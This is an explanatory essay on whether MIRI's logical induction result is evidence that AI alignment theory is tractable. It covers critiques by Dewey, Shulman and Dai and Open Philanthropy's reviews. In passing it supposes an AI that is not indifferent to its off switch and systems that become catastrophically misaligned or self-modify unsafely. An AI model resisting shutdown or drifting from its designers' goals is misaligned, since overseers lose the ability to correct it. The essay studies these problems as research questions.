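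Soares agreed that neither paper was compelling alone, but he found it interesting that the simplest ways of getting the two properties seemed incompatible. Garrabrant had the idea for logical induction on his walk to work. In MIRI's *New paper* (2016), which announced it, Soares wrote that Garrabrant had developed it while trying to get both properties at once, about six months after MIRI described the open problem.

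Soares's other examples came from game theory and decision theory:

- Two different programs can cooperate in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma without leaving themselves open to exploitation. Each one looks for a proof that the other will cooperate, and cooperates if it finds one. Critch used a version of Löb's theorem, a result about what formal systems can prove about their own proofs, to show that both searches can succeed.
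- Players who learn about each other from experience need to start by giving some probability to what the others will actually do. It is hard to find a large class of strategies for which this holds, because each player has to be able to model players as complicated as itself. MIRI researchers and their collaborators found one using reflective oracles, imaginary devices that answer questions about programs that can consult the same device.
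- In Newcomb's problem, a reliable predictor puts $1 million in a closed box only if it expects you to leave behind a second box containing $1,000. People who reason only about what their choice causes take both boxes and usually find the closed one empty. In medical versions, a gene causes both a harmless habit and a disease, and people who treat the habit as bad news give it up for nothing. Soares and Fallenstein found a rule that does better than the first group in Newcomb's problem and better than the second in the medical one. It uses diagrams of cause and effect to represent links that are not causal, such as the link between a decision and an accurate prediction of it.

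Because of these cases, the argument does not rest on logical induction alone, but they support it less than they seem to. Soares picked them as MIRI's most interesting findings and did not list the attempts that failed, so readers can't infer from them how often the approach works.

The explanation gives a reason to expect quick progress only on problems that other researchers have avoided because they are awkward to state or fall between disciplines, not on problems that many people have already attacked with suitable tools. And if MIRI started with the easiest problems, the next ones in the same area may take longer.

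### The argument step by step

Soares and Critch made these points in answers, slides and replies to reviewers. Put together, they form an argument with five premises:

1. **Logical uncertainty looked intractable.** I. J. Good had recognized the difficulty in 1950, and Critch expected to wait at least another decade. Critics who think the problem was merely neglected say that it looked harder than it was.
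2. **A small group found a good idealized solution quickly.** The critics mostly accept this premise.
3. **An idealized solution is real progress towards aligning AI.** Critics who say that logical induction left the practical problem untouched reject this premise.
4. **The speed came from MIRI's method and its judgement about which problems were ripe.** Critics who say that one success is weak evidence reject this premise, because luck could also explain a single success.
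5. **Other alignment problems are similar enough for the same approach to work.** The same critics reject this premise too, since one solved problem reveals little about the rest.

The conclusion is that other alignment problems that look intractable may also yield quickly once capable people work on them.

The word "may" allows a weak and a strong reading of the conclusion. On the weak reading, the fact that a problem looks intractable, even to people who work on it, does not prove that it will take decades to solve. One example is enough to establish this, and the first two premises supply it. Critch's "perhaps" and "might" commit him to little more. On the strong reading, the remaining problems will probably be solved at a similar pace. Someone would need to believe this before counting on theory to be ready in time, and it requires all five premises.

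The fifteen months are counted from Soares's forecast, but the work began earlier. Abram Demski, who joined MIRI's staff after the result, had worked on a probability distribution over logical sentences in 2012, and his impossibility proof with Will Sawin came a year later. Three or four years is a fairer estimate of the whole effort. That is still short for a problem that old, and the effort was small. MIRI had three researchers in June 2015, and Garrabrant joined only that year. By the autumn of 2016, according to its fundraising appeal, it had seven technical research staff and a total annual budget of about $1.75 million.

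The fourth premise matters most to Soares's reading of the result. He told Open Philanthropy that choosing which leads to follow was a matter of mathematical intuition, and that such intuitions are very hard to convey. He hoped outsiders could judge them more objectively as MIRI built a record of solving problems or failing to. On this view, logical induction is evidence in favor of MIRI's researchers and their way of working.

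Jessica Taylor, also one of the paper's authors, described that way of working in the October session. The researchers started with the vague problem of how to reason well about uncertain mathematical statements. They turned parts of it into formal requirements and candidate algorithms, and proved that some things were possible and others were not. Eventually they found a way to satisfy many of the requirements at once. Taylor wanted MIRI to do much more of this kind of work.

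One success could also speed up others regardless of the method behind it, because the solution might itself be a tool for the next problem. In the September announcement, MIRI saw a good chance that logical induction would open up questions in decision theory, game theory and other areas that had "long seemed intractable". Benson-Tilsen reported early signs of this in October. Researchers could now write down models of agents that use a logical inductor to understand the world, and some of these agents learned sensible beliefs about their own actions and the consequences. Soares said the new ideas in decision theory were at a very early stage.

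### What its holders did not claim

Soares claimed less for the result than the argument built on it might suggest. In October he said that logical induction "isn't that big a result". He said it was mathematically exciting and answered some longstanding philosophical questions, but was only one step on a path, not terribly useful in isolation and not a tool for aligning AI systems. In the fundraising appeal he called it a promising step towards naturalized AIXI and added that nobody yet knew how far it could go towards a general theory of ideal reasoning with limited resources.

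Soares also did not promise practical algorithms. One reviewer had complained that methods like MIRI's, which work through every possible proof, take exponential time. Soares replied that the existing ideal methods could not run on any computer, so for his purposes even a "doubly exponential" algorithm was an advance.

MIRI's staff did not expect logical induction to impress everyone. One of them gave a 70% chance that, among machine learning researchers who found AIXI useful and spent a couple of hours on logical induction, at least 40% would find it at least a third as interesting or useful as AIXI. The same person thought that researchers who saw no use for Solomonoff induction would probably see none for logical induction either.

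Soares also declined to forecast the next success when someone asked how close MIRI was to closing the basic gaps in its understanding of good reasoning. He answered that mathematical insight is notoriously difficult to predict. This unpredictability weakens the strong form of the argument. Critch's guess about logical induction was too pessimistic by at least about nine years, and a guess about another problem could be too optimistic by as much.

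Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, set out the expected order of progress in an email that Soares published with his replies to the reviewers, using an AI's off switch as the example. The first step is to get past joking that holding the switch might be dangerous and recognize the open problem of making a machine indifferent to whether anyone presses it. The second is a solution that assumes unlimited computing power. The third, which Yudkowsky placed "much later", is a version that works with whatever machine learning techniques people are using by then. He warned that actual gains in safety from deployable solutions might take a long time to arrive. Logical induction belongs to the second step, so how quickly it was found is evidence about how fast idealized solutions can arrive, but doesn't settle how long the third step will take.

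## The case that the idealized solution left the practical problem untouched

Yudkowsky expected a long wait between a solution that assumes unlimited computing power and one that works with real machine learning. Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, argued in 2017 that MIRI's theory would probably not help with the first advanced AI systems at all. He was assessing all of highly reliable agent design, MIRI's name for its research on induction, decision theory, logical uncertainty and reasoning about smarter agents. Colleagues and MIRI staff disputed parts of his draft. He published it as a snapshot of his beliefs and said some of them were very likely mistaken, though he didn't know which.

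Dewey and his colleagues had spent more than 100 hours trying to write down why MIRI considered this research necessary. The version he found most convincing has four steps:

1. Advanced AI will have a huge impact, and people may be unable to intervene once it is capable enough.
2. Designers who lack a satisfying account of how an AI should reason and decide will make many mistakes.
3. Even minor mistakes are likely to make the system catastrophically misaligned.
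4. Designers therefore need that account before they build the system.

He agreed that AIXI and causal decision theory are unsatisfying, that some design mistakes would be catastrophic, and that people should be very worried about an advanced AI if nobody can describe what it is doing. But he doubted that MIRI's research would provide that description.

### A kind of theory that nobody had used on a working system

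Dewey called MIRI's method a "complete axiomatic approach". Researchers look for axioms that fully describe some aspect of reasoning, choosing them because they are desirable in themselves or have desirable consequences. The logical induction criterion fits this pattern because one condition on betting implies many other good properties.

He looked for a case in which someone had used such a description to predict, explain or fix a problem in a real AI system, or to design a system that avoided one, but found none. His main examples were AIXI and Solomonoff induction, because they are very close to MIRI's work and did not seem to have been useful for real systems. Two accomplished machine learning researchers had told him that AIXI inspired their work, and he thought a theory of logical uncertainty might also inspire researchers, but MIRI was claiming much more than inspiration. He reasoned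 that if the approach were going to work on advanced AI, some early result should already work on current AI.

Soares replied publicly that he thought AIXI had had little influence partly because it combined ideas the field already used, such as penalizing complex hypotheses and searching a tree of possible plans, so people who knew those ideas gained little from seeing them put together. He cited the work of Claude Shannon, Alan Turing and Thomas Bayes as examples of useful basic theory. In his view, such theory helps people know which formal tools suit a problem and whether they are making progress on it. Machine learning researchers still find Bayesian justifications useful, and he expected a good formal model of reasoning under logical uncertainty to be similarly useful.

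Dewey's evidence comes from a small sample, and he granted that the lack of applications might only mean that few people had tried. AIXI was only 17 years old in 2017, and Deep Blue came decades after Shannon's chess paper. But weak chess programs were searching Shannon's tree within ten years of his paper, while Dewey found nothing comparable for Solomonoff induction after 53 years.

Soares's examples have the opposite weakness, because he chose them from theories that succeeded. They show that abstract theory can shape engineering, which Dewey did not dispute. He cited Turing, Maxwell, Einstein and Nash as reasons to take basic science seriously. Soares's examples don't show how many equally elegant theories never had a practical use.

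Like Bayes's theorem, logical induction concerns only belief and doesn't try to describe a whole agent, so AIXI's poor record counts less against it. But a doctor can apply Bayes's theorem to a test result with a pencil, and a chess program can search Shannon's tree a few moves deep. Garrabrant and colleagues offered no version of their algorithm that needs little compute and has comparable uses, and in this respect logical induction resembles AIXI.

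### Whether an approximation keeps the properties that mattered

Applying MIRI's axioms exactly may take far too much computation, in which case engineers would have to approximate them. Dewey thought it plausible that no satisfactory approximation exists, or that approximations would lose most of the properties that made the axioms attractive. He said he had not gathered evidence on this.

The logical induction algorithm illustrates the worry. It resists exploitation because it eventually takes every efficient trader into account. A version that considered only a hundred traders would take less computation, but it would be guaranteed to resist only those hundred.

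In an online discussion of MIRI's later work, one sceptic said that doing decision theory while ignoring the resources computation requires is like designing a vehicle while ignoring drag. A defender answered that practical systems will come close enough to satisfying the logical induction criterion for many of its consequences to carry over. The defender offered this as an intuition, and the logical induction paper does not prove it.

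Dewey's broadest doubt was whether the concepts would be useful. In theory, a neural network that predicts its next input might approximate Solomonoff induction, but knowing this might not help anyone understand how the network works or how it might fail. Much of his remaining hope for MIRI's approach depended on the possibility that advanced AI would not look much like the machine learning of 2017. The most capable systems of 2026 are still neural networks, so that hope is weaker now.

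Soares had answered a similar doubt a year earlier. An Open Philanthropy reviewer thought that paradoxes of self-reference would not be a problem for practical AI, because real agents will rely on heuristics and use logic only where it helps. Soares replied that if the heuristics approximate something that wouldn't work, the approximation probably won't work well either. He added that diagonalization, which means constructing a question so that whatever answer a system gives is wrong, is not specific to systems based on logic. The sentence about its own market price is an example, since a similar sentence can be written about any forecaster's published forecasts.

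This is a good reason not to assume that approximation removes a paradox. But it shows only that a broken ideal is a bad thing to approximate, not that an approximation to a sound ideal will be sound, which was Dewey's question. A heuristic also doesn't have to approximate any ideal. Soares himself agreed with another reviewer that principled probabilistic reasoning probably wouldn't have the same trouble with self-reference as formal proof, and he noted that people trust themselves most of the time.

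Soares also said that advanced AI would almost certainly not be based on logic. MIRI used logic because mathematicians have good tools for writing down claims such as "this program outputs 7". He thought his real disagreements with the reviewers were about how hard it is to align a smarter-than-human system without a principled understanding of its reasoning, and how far basic research can influence which kind of AI comes first. Logical induction provides little evidence on either question.

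### Good behaviour in the limit and good behaviour now

One of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers made a more concrete objection in 2016, when reviewing *Inductive Coherence*, a forerunner of logical induction. The paper's method guarantees that a predictor will eventually exploit certain patterns. The adviser thought this guarantee concerned the predictor's power and had little to do with its safety. A system could never detect some class of patterns and still be safe, if it is well calibrated and stays suitably uncertain about what it can't prove. And a system that meets the guarantee could be dangerous when its computing time is limited, because the guarantee allows it to assign certainty to a claim it has not proved, as long as it would correct itself with more time.

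The adviser wanted to know "if a fixed system is behaving reasonably or not", and gave double Q-learning as an example of useful research. Q-learning is a popular way to train a program by reward. The program estimates how much future reward each possible action will bring, and updates its estimates assuming it will later choose whichever action has the highest estimate.

Suppose ten actions are all worth exactly 0, and random errors make some estimates too high and others too low. The highest estimate will nearly always be above 0, so the program overestimates the value of its best action. Double Q-learning uses one set of estimates to choose the action and a second set, with separate errors, to estimate its value. An error that makes an action look best therefore no longer inflates its estimated value. Researchers applied this fix to deep neural networks, and performance improved.

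Q-learning is a good example for another reason, which the adviser did not mention. Its basic form stores a separate value estimate for every situation and action. Mathematicians have proved that these estimates converge to the correct values under suitable conditions, but they can still be too high for as long as anyone runs the program.

The adviser's objection also applies to logical induction, though the adviser was not reviewing it. A logical inductor still satisfies the criterion if its prices are changed on finitely many days. Every real machine runs for only finitely many days, so knowing that a machine satisfies the criterion would not rule out any particular mistake during its lifetime. Logical induction guarantees calibration, which the adviser cared about, but only in the long run. The paper's algorithm might do better than the criterion requires, but its guarantees are also long-run.

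Soares did not defend long-run guarantees as a test of safety. He agreed that work like double Q-learning was worth focusing on, but thought that machine learning researchers were already well placed to do it and that MIRI could add more elsewhere. He hoped dedicated research could change how people build AI as much as the move from expert systems, which follow hand-written rules, to deep learning had. This is a reasonable way to divide the work, but someone else would still have to show that a system designed with MIRI's theory behaves well with the computing power it actually has.

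### Whether ordinary research would solve the problems anyway

Even if a theory of reasoning is necessary, MIRI may not need to be the one to find it. In an online discussion of MIRI's work on self-modifying programs, a graduate student said most of the problems MIRI was studying were prerequisites for any AI, safe or not. The student expected other researchers to solve them as a side effect of work on more fundamental problems, and thought mathematical logic was making the issues harder to see.

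The participants discussed a program that rewrites itself a billion times. If each rewrite has a small, independent chance of disaster, disaster becomes almost certain. One participant argued that proofs were an obvious starting point, since a chain of proofs can stay about as reliable as its axioms. The student proposed using probability theory instead, and Benya Fallenstein worked out an example.

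Suppose the program has a quality score X between 0 and 1, where 0 means an irreversible catastrophe, and the expected score after each rewrite is at least as high as the current score. If X starts at 0.99, its expected value at any later time is still at least 0.99. Since no score can be higher than 1, the probability that the later score is above 0 must be at least 99%. The total risk of catastrophe therefore stays at or below 1%, however many rewrites there are.

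Fallenstein objected that this condition mostly restates the goal without explaining how to meet it. The student replied that restating a problem matters because the new form suggests approaches. MIRI defends its own idealized theories in much the same way, so the student disagreed more with MIRI's choice of mathematics than with doing theory first.

Another participant, replying to the point about side effects, thought MIRI's results were very likely to be either necessary for any AI or useless for any AI, but that finding the necessary ones early would still give people more time to understand what they were building. This head start would be less useful if, as the participant also expected, even a very successful research programme produced a heap of interesting ideas with few clues about which were most important.

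Dewey, drawing on Paul Christiano's writing, thought an approach he called "learning to reason from humans" might make most of MIRI's theory unnecessary. Developers would train a system to reason in ways that match human examples or that people approve of, so it could reach a very harmful decision only through a series of steps that people endorse. Christiano argued that even a vague model of people is enough to show that the user does not want to be killed, and that a roughly correct system would ask the user what to do and improve from there.

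Dewey also expected that if a lack of theory caused failures, some would probably appear in earlier, weaker systems, where researchers could notice them and respond. He granted that others would appear only in very capable systems.

Soares was less confident that developers could fix such problems late. He compared early design mistakes to a decision in the C programming language in the early 1970s. C marks the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length at the start. This choice was still a major source of security holes decades later. It is a good example of a small early decision causing lasting problems, but weaker evidence that designers need new theory, because the alternative he named, storing the length, needed no theoretical breakthrough.

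In the same reply, Soares softened the third step of Dewey's summary. He didn't think AI code had to be free of bugs, and he thought a seriously flawed design would most likely just fail to work. He worried more about a careful team that could easily see its system was misaligned but couldn't work out how to align it in a reasonable time.

### What Dewey's percentages measure

Dewey estimated a probability of about 20% that highly reliable agent design would significantly help researchers build aligned AI around the time when advanced AI first becomes possible. The estimate assumes that the research reaches a high level of maturity and that people do relatively little other alignment research. It reflects his doubts about whether the theory would apply and the fact that few AI researchers strongly supported the research.

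The figure falls to about 10% when he drops the assumption about other research. He was roughly 75% confident that other work, especially learning to reason from humans, was more promising, and he expected that work to leave MIRI's theory with little to add. He considered 10% the relevant number for decisions. It would have been lower, but he respected MIRI's researchers and counted their greater optimism as strong evidence for the theory.

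Both figures are conditional on the theory maturing, so they don't measure tractability. Logical induction's quick arrival may make the rest of the theory more likely to be finished, but it doesn't make a finished theory more useful. Suppose, for illustration, that the theory had a 20% chance of maturing in time. Multiplied by Dewey's 10%, that gives a 2% chance that it matures and helps. If logical induction doubled the chance of maturity to 40%, the combined chance would be 4%, and even if the theory were certain to mature, it would be only 10%. Someone who wants to change Dewey's mind therefore has to show that this kind of theory applies to real systems. He said that attempts to apply it would be very informative.

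He allowed that a theory of logical uncertainty, in particular, might turn out to be necessary for making systems that learn from humans reliable, though he thought this unlikely. He also pointed out that other researchers and funders were likely to neglect the problems MIRI worked on. He was therefore excited to support some of the work and thought MIRI was about the right size for it, but he was ambivalent about funding its expansion.

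### A "genius technical insight" with little use for alignment

One can admire logical induction and still agree with Dewey. A participant in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, an online discussion of an essay of the same name by Landau-Taylor (2025), called logical induction "a genius technical insight in general" but did not think it was "that valuable" for aligning AI. The participant considered it about as valuable for that purpose as "random philosophy", and expected most people to disagree.

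Another participant replied that this was moving the goalposts. They argued that researchers had named certain problems as critical to alignment, that Garrabrant had solved or helped solve parts of them, and that laying better foundations was the point of the work. This is a fair reply to anyone who accepted MIRI's list of problems and changed the standard after one was solved, but it doesn't answer Dewey, who had doubted from the start that solving the problems on the list would help.

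Yudkowsky gave a better answer in an email about the expected order of progress, part of which Soares published. He wrote that progress in AI safety at the time mainly looked like progress in conceptual clarity. His example was Stuart Armstrong's original proposal for making a machine indifferent to its off switch. The proposal completely failed to work, but Yudkowsky still counted it as a lot of progress, because people who have seen it know there is an open problem.

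He also thought that techniques people can use in a safe AI would probably have very simple cores that take about three paragraphs to explain. When one of MIRI's solutions looked hard, he took that as a sign that its researchers were still "flailing around" in a confusing subject, and he did not expect the complicated parts to carry over to real AI systems.

On this view, the parts of the logical induction algorithm that need the most computation, such as its search for stable prices and its endless list of traders, were never likely to be used in practice. The simple idea of judging a reasoner by whether an efficient bettor could win unlimited money from it at limited risk might be. This greatly weakens complaints about how much computation the algorithm needs, but its defenders would still need to show that the idea changes how someone designs or checks a real system. Dewey was writing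 about a year after the result appeared, so the lack of applications in 2017 was only weak evidence against the theory, though the evidence becomes stronger the longer that lack continues.

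## The case that one success is weak evidence

Even if idealized solutions eventually help engineers, finding one quickly doesn't show that the next will come quickly. Three years before logical induction appeared, people were already arguing about how much a success by MIRI would prove. Peter Hurford (2013), in *How does MIRI Know it Has a Medium Probability of Success?*, asked readers of the discussion site LessWrong about the basis for Yudkowsky's statements that MIRI had a "medium" chance of succeeding.

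Yudkowsky defined success as building a "Friendly AI", a very capable system with good effects on the world. He asked why, if this were a regular mathematics problem with no great stakes, you wouldn't expect workshops and paid researchers to produce progress. A commenter replied that MIRI would make progress but might not succeed, because it was in a race with people working on the easier problem of building AI that might not be safe. In the commenter's view, getting 80% of the way would be worth nothing if those people finished first.

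When the question came up again in MIRI's October 2016 session, Soares cited logical induction as a good sign of progress. Whether it is also a sign of success depends on how much we can infer about the other problems from solving one.

### Two developments as big as Pearl's

Carl Shulman, himself a research fellow at MIRI, made the most detailed sceptical case in Hurford's thread. He was glad that MIRI existed and thought it had reduced the risk from AI, but he doubted that it had even a 10% chance of preventing a catastrophe that would otherwise happen. MIRI had a small share of the world's AI talent, and its plan at the time required a small team to build a safe AI of a new design before anyone else built an unsafe one.

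Yudkowsky asked Shulman to name "the first next goal you think I can't achieve", one so unlikely that achieving it would make Shulman give up his way of forecasting. Shulman named two developments in AI that people like Peter Norvig, who co-wrote the field's standard textbook, would judge to be as big as Judea Pearl's causal networks.

Pearl's networks are a high standard to match. They are diagrams in which arrows run from causes to effects, and each variable needs probabilities only for the combinations of its direct causes' values. A full table for 20 yes-or-no variables has more than a million probabilities, but a network needs at most 160 probabilities if no variable has more than three direct causes. Pearl won the 2011 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for his work on probabilistic and causal reasoning.

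Shulman said that two such developments would make him stop complaining. He thought they would strongly support the idea that MIRI could be more productive than the rest of the AI field, but would not be enough to make building a Friendly AI likely.

He didn't explain why he chose two, but another of his remarks suggests a reason. Repeated successes are hard to attribute to luck, because the luck has to recur each time, whereas a hidden talent can explain them all. Suppose that one research group in 100 is exceptional and solves 80% of the problems it tries, while the others solve 10%. One success raises the chance that a group is exceptional from 1% to only about 7%, but a second raises it to 39% and a third to 84%.

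### What a sceptic has to say in advance

Yudkowsky accepted that two breakthroughs would be enough to change Shulman's mind, but asked whether both were necessary. If Shulman thought MIRI could manage one, he already had a lot of confidence in MIRI. If he thought even one was nearly impossible, he should abandon his view after the first. So Yudkowsky wanted to know the "least impossible thing" that Shulman's view ruled out.

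Yudkowsky (2013) had made a similar point in *Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager is Even Worse*, which discusses the physicist Enrico Fermi, who put the chance of a nuclear chain reaction at 10%. Yudkowsky argued that once a chain reaction turned out to be possible, good procedure was to go back and find out what had gone wrong in the reasoning. Joe Carlsmith applies the same logic to people who dismiss the risk from AI, arguing that if their credence is very small, they should be very confident that they will never end up worried. Someone who gives a claim a 1% chance today, and whose forecasts are consistent, can give at most a 2% chance to ever raising that figure to 50%.

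Yudkowsky's rule is sound, but a sceptic has to update a lot only if the success was much more likely on the optimist's view than on the sceptic's own. Events that good forecasters give a 10% chance happen one time in ten, so Fermi's figure could have been reasonable even though the event occurred. An unlikely event is also not always evidence for the rival theory. Winning a lottery at ten million to one is not evidence of skill, because skill doesn't improve the odds.

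Shulman said he would not be surprised if people at MIRI's workshops made progress in line with their known ability, or somewhat faster. Because MIRI was looking at strange problems, a somewhat higher rate of interesting results than usual would not surprise him either. He would be surprised if work on those problems systematically produced huge gains on actual AI problems. He offered to choose a more precise test from a list of what MIRI planned to attempt over the next one, three and five years, but he and Yudkowsky did not settle on a test.

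### Who should judge

Shulman's second test was to have a jury of independent AI experts rate the research from MIRI's workshops against the work of people with similar or better credentials, as far as possible without knowing who had done which work. If the jury found MIRI many times more productive, he would say that his model was badly wrong. He didn't think Yudkowsky would predict a win for MIRI.

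Yudkowsky called evaluation by academics "a terrible test" of anything that lacks overwhelming evidence. He said that several ideas he considered sound would fail it, including the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, molecular nanotechnology (building things atom by atom) and cryonics (preserving the dead in the hope of reviving them). Shulman replied that nanotechnology was a poor example, because a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences had called it possible and those who doubted its promised timetable had been largely right.

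All three examples involved ideas that were still in dispute, so they couldn't show that academics judge such ideas badly. Yudkowsky's fourth example was stronger. He said that, until recently, the claim that high-carb diets are not necessarily good for you would have failed the same test. His objection applies more strongly to judgments of importance than to judgments of correctness. Any competent mathematician can check a proof in *Logical Induction*, but judging whether the theorem helps with alignment depends on views about future AI that few experts had examined closely in 2013.

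Another participant, who worked with MIRI, wanted judges who would first spend hundreds of hours on the arguments, and named Scott Aaronson, Peter Norvig, Stuart Russell and Michael Nielsen. This would fix the problem of uninformed judges, but people willing to spend that long on MIRI's ideas may be unusually sympathetic to them. Yudkowsky also noticed this tendency, but attributed it to the strength of the ideas.

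Rob Bensinger reported in MIRI's 2016 session that Aaronson had come to think logical induction was important and theoretically interesting. But Aaronson was only one of the four, and he was judging a single paper, whereas Shulman had asked for a comparison of productivity. Open Philanthropy's review by twelve anonymous experts was closer to Shulman's proposal, but it covered papers from before that result.

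### Hearing about the problem that fell

Successes attract attention and failures mostly don't, so a record of the cases people have heard about will look too good. This selection effect came up in Hurford's thread when Yudkowsky gave an example of beating the odds. He had written a hugely popular piece of Harry Potter fan fiction and used it to recruit mathematics olympiad medallists, which he thought sceptics would have called impossible. Shulman replied that Yudkowsky had tried several methods, including a book on rationality and written exercises, and that one had worked while most had wasted time and money.

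The same thing could have happened with MIRI's five open problems. Suppose each had an independent 20% chance of being solved within five years. The chance that at least one would be solved is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. Someone who heard only about logical induction would see a success that had a 20% chance, even though at least one success among the five was likely.

However, MIRI published its list of problems before the result, so anyone can count the ones that were not solved. Selection is therefore less of a worry here than for most success stories. It is also less of a worry for people who were already following MIRI, as Shulman was, than for people who first heard of MIRI through the paper.

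Yudkowsky complained that however many impossible things he did, the next person he met could raise the same objection, that they had heard of him only because he had done them. He had a point, since a critic who discounts every success this way can never learn from a track record. But a simple remedy is to write down a forecast and count only what happens afterwards.

Selection can also make a field look harder than it is. In *Outside View(s) and MIRI's FAI Endgame*, Wei Dai (2013) argued that philosophers have fully solved virtually none of their significant problems. He concluded that a team that must settle several of them to build a safe AI should expect to get some wrong. A commenter replied that once people solve a philosophical problem, they stop calling it philosophy and assign it to a science. Philosophy's record therefore leaves out many of its successes. Logical uncertainty may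 become an example, since philosophers had discussed it for decades and the best answer is now mathematical.

### What one problem tells you about another

Dai had already stated the sceptics' main principle in Hurford's thread. He wrote that after someone achieves an "impossible success", you should raise your estimate of their chances on problems of similar difficulty in related fields that use similar skills. Their chances on much harder problems, or in fields that need very different skills, also rise a little but remain low. Shulman was sympathetic, and said he could be convinced that a brilliant young scientist might well do work worthy of a Nobel Prize or Fields Medal, but not that they would do it ten times, because nobody ever has.

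How much solving one problem should raise your confidence about solving others depends on whether they share something that makes them all easy or all hard. Suppose a problem that is ripe for solution has a 60% chance of being solved within five years, and an unripe one has a 10% chance. If you can't tell which kind a problem is and consider both equally likely, you give it a 35% chance.

- If all five problems are ripe or unripe together, one success makes it about 86% likely that they are ripe. The chance for each of the others rises from 35% to 53%.
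- If each problem is ripe or unripe independently, one success tells you nothing about the others. Their chances stay at 35%.

MIRI's list lies somewhere between these extremes. Logical induction includes theorems on self-trust that bear directly on reasoning about smarter reasoners, but it is much less relevant to specifying what goals refer to. Building a safe AI is much harder than any problem on the list, and it is a different kind of work.

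Dai thought the problems that turned out to be easier were generally those where people could check a proposed answer, for example with a proof or an experiment. The philosophical problems in designing a safe AI did not seem to him to be like that. Logical induction fits his pattern, since anyone who accepts the betting criterion can check the proof that the algorithm meets it. It's harder to say what proof would show that a machine has understood what its makers meant by a goal. Dai's greatest fear was that Yudkowsky would get such a problem wrong and believe his solution was right. Where answers are hard to check, even a string of apparent successes would be weak evidence.

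Yudkowsky expected the problems to be more alike than this. He argued that the real answers to hard philosophical questions should fit on a page or less once the confusion is gone. If so, skill at clearing up confusion might carry over from one problem to the next. Dai replied that an answer's length has little to do with how hard it is to find. For example, P versus NP, a question in computer science, has a yes-or-no answer that is hard to find. The question is whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check.

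### Logical induction against Shulman's bar

By the end of 2016, logical induction had not met Shulman's standard. He had asked for two developments, and logical induction was only one, even if Soares was right that it made serious progress on two or three of MIRI's problems. It was also smaller than Pearl's networks in the sense Shulman meant. AI researchers were using Pearl's networks in working systems, whereas Garrabrant and colleagues called their own algorithm impractical. Soares also said the result wasn't that big.

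Yudkowsky had expected breakthroughs specific to safety to excite AI researchers less than a general tool like Pearl's, even if the mathematics was just as hard. That is a reason not to judge the result too strictly by how famous it became, but there still hasn't been a second breakthrough.

Failing to meet Shulman's standard is only weak evidence that alignment theory is intractable. He set the standard for a much stronger claim, that a small team could outdo the rest of the AI field. Alignment theory could be quite tractable even if that claim is false.

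Shulman's milder forecasts are more relevant. They included a somewhat higher rate of interesting results from strange problems, which is close to what happened and to Soares's own explanation of "low-hanging fruit on strange branches". Shulman could therefore satisfy Yudkowsky's rule by raising his opinion of MIRI's researchers a little and keeping the rest of his view. A sceptic who had expected MIRI to produce nothing of mathematical value would have to change their view much more.

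Shulman's forecasts left a wide gap between "interesting results" and two developments on Pearl's scale, and logical induction falls in that gap. Yudkowsky had raised this case when he asked what a single breakthrough would mean. MIRI's supporters can fairly say that the result was better than an ordinary interesting paper and that Shulman never said how much such a result should change his view. They can also expect somewhat faster progress on the problems closest to logical uncertainty. To expect the same pace on the rest of the list, they would need a second success, preferably on a largely unrelated problem.

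## What outside reviewers concluded before and after the result

In 2016 Open Philanthropy asked independent experts to judge MIRI's work, largely as Shulman had proposed three years earlier. Logical induction already existed, but nearly all the reviewers worked without seeing it. A year later another expert reviewed logical induction, and Open Philanthropy more than doubled its annual support for MIRI. The two grants let us compare what well-placed outsiders thought of MIRI's research with and without the result.

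### Who reviewed what

MIRI submitted five results from the previous 18 months, all in highly reliable agent design. Four were about logical uncertainty: *Inductive Coherence*, *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, an unfinished draft by Vadim Kosoy called *Optimal Predictors*, and logical induction. The fifth, *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, was about programs that reason about programs like themselves.

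Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei took part as technical advisers. Two of them read each of the four written papers. The outside reviewers, seven computer science professors and one graduate student, reviewed the same papers. They did not review logical induction because MIRI had not written it up and had asked for confidentiality. MIRI presented it to Daniel Dewey and Christiano, who each wrote a review. The advisers and grant staff then met for a day to discuss how relevant MIRI's agenda was to reducing risk and how much progress MIRI had made on it.

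### Good work on a doubtful problem

Open Philanthropy reported that reviewers found most of the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. It summarized the advisers' view as being that the total output was comparable to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers thought a supervised student would have done substantially more.

The advisers generally didn't think solving the agenda's problems would be crucial. They agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. The funder called its low estimate of the agenda's value particularly tentative. Of the advisers, Christiano had thought about these topics the longest and tended to be the most optimistic.

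The individual reviews show that a paper's technical quality and its relevance can differ widely. Fallenstein and Kumar used higher-order logic (HOL), a formal language for proof-checking software, to study a program that may install a new version of itself only after proving that version safe. Each new version must follow the same rule. They got around the obstacle from Gödel's theorem by giving each version slightly stronger assumptions than its successor, so a program that has to survive more upgrades must assume that more sets of a certain very large kind exist.

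In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), the outside reviewer of this paper called its results "an important milestone" and guessed that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately. One adviser thought the paper looked like the most impressive MIRI work they knew of, but rated it less promising than usual for safety because they doubted that practical AI would face the problem.

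The adviser for *Asymptotic Convergence* thought there was a reasonable safety case for studying logical uncertainty, since systems people understand better in theory are probably safer, but saw little in the paper that addressed the difficulty. One outside reviewer wrote that a competent graduate student could derive the main results "in a day or two". The other estimated that an expert would need a couple of weeks, plus a month or two to write up a correct proof.

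### Why the first grant was $500,000

Open Philanthropy had considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more full-time researchers. It gave $500,000 for one year, mainly because it had doubts about the research. It thought one could make a case for any amount from nothing to $1.5 million a year.

Most of the funder's reasons for giving MIRI any money had little to do with the five results, so the $500,000 doesn't measure how good it thought the research was. MIRI had helped to explain the alignment problem early on and might draw more technical people into the field, and its senior staff had spent a lot of time on the review. The funder said its assessment could be wrong, since few people were clearly qualified to judge such unusual work. It expected that renewing the grant in two years would require a stronger and more easily checked case for the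 theory, impressive results from MIRI's newer machine learning agenda, or some other new benefit.

### What Soares predicted

Before the reviews came in, Nick Beckstead, who led the investigation, asked Soares to predict them. Soares gave a probability that an outside reviewer would call each paper bad, "meh" or good:

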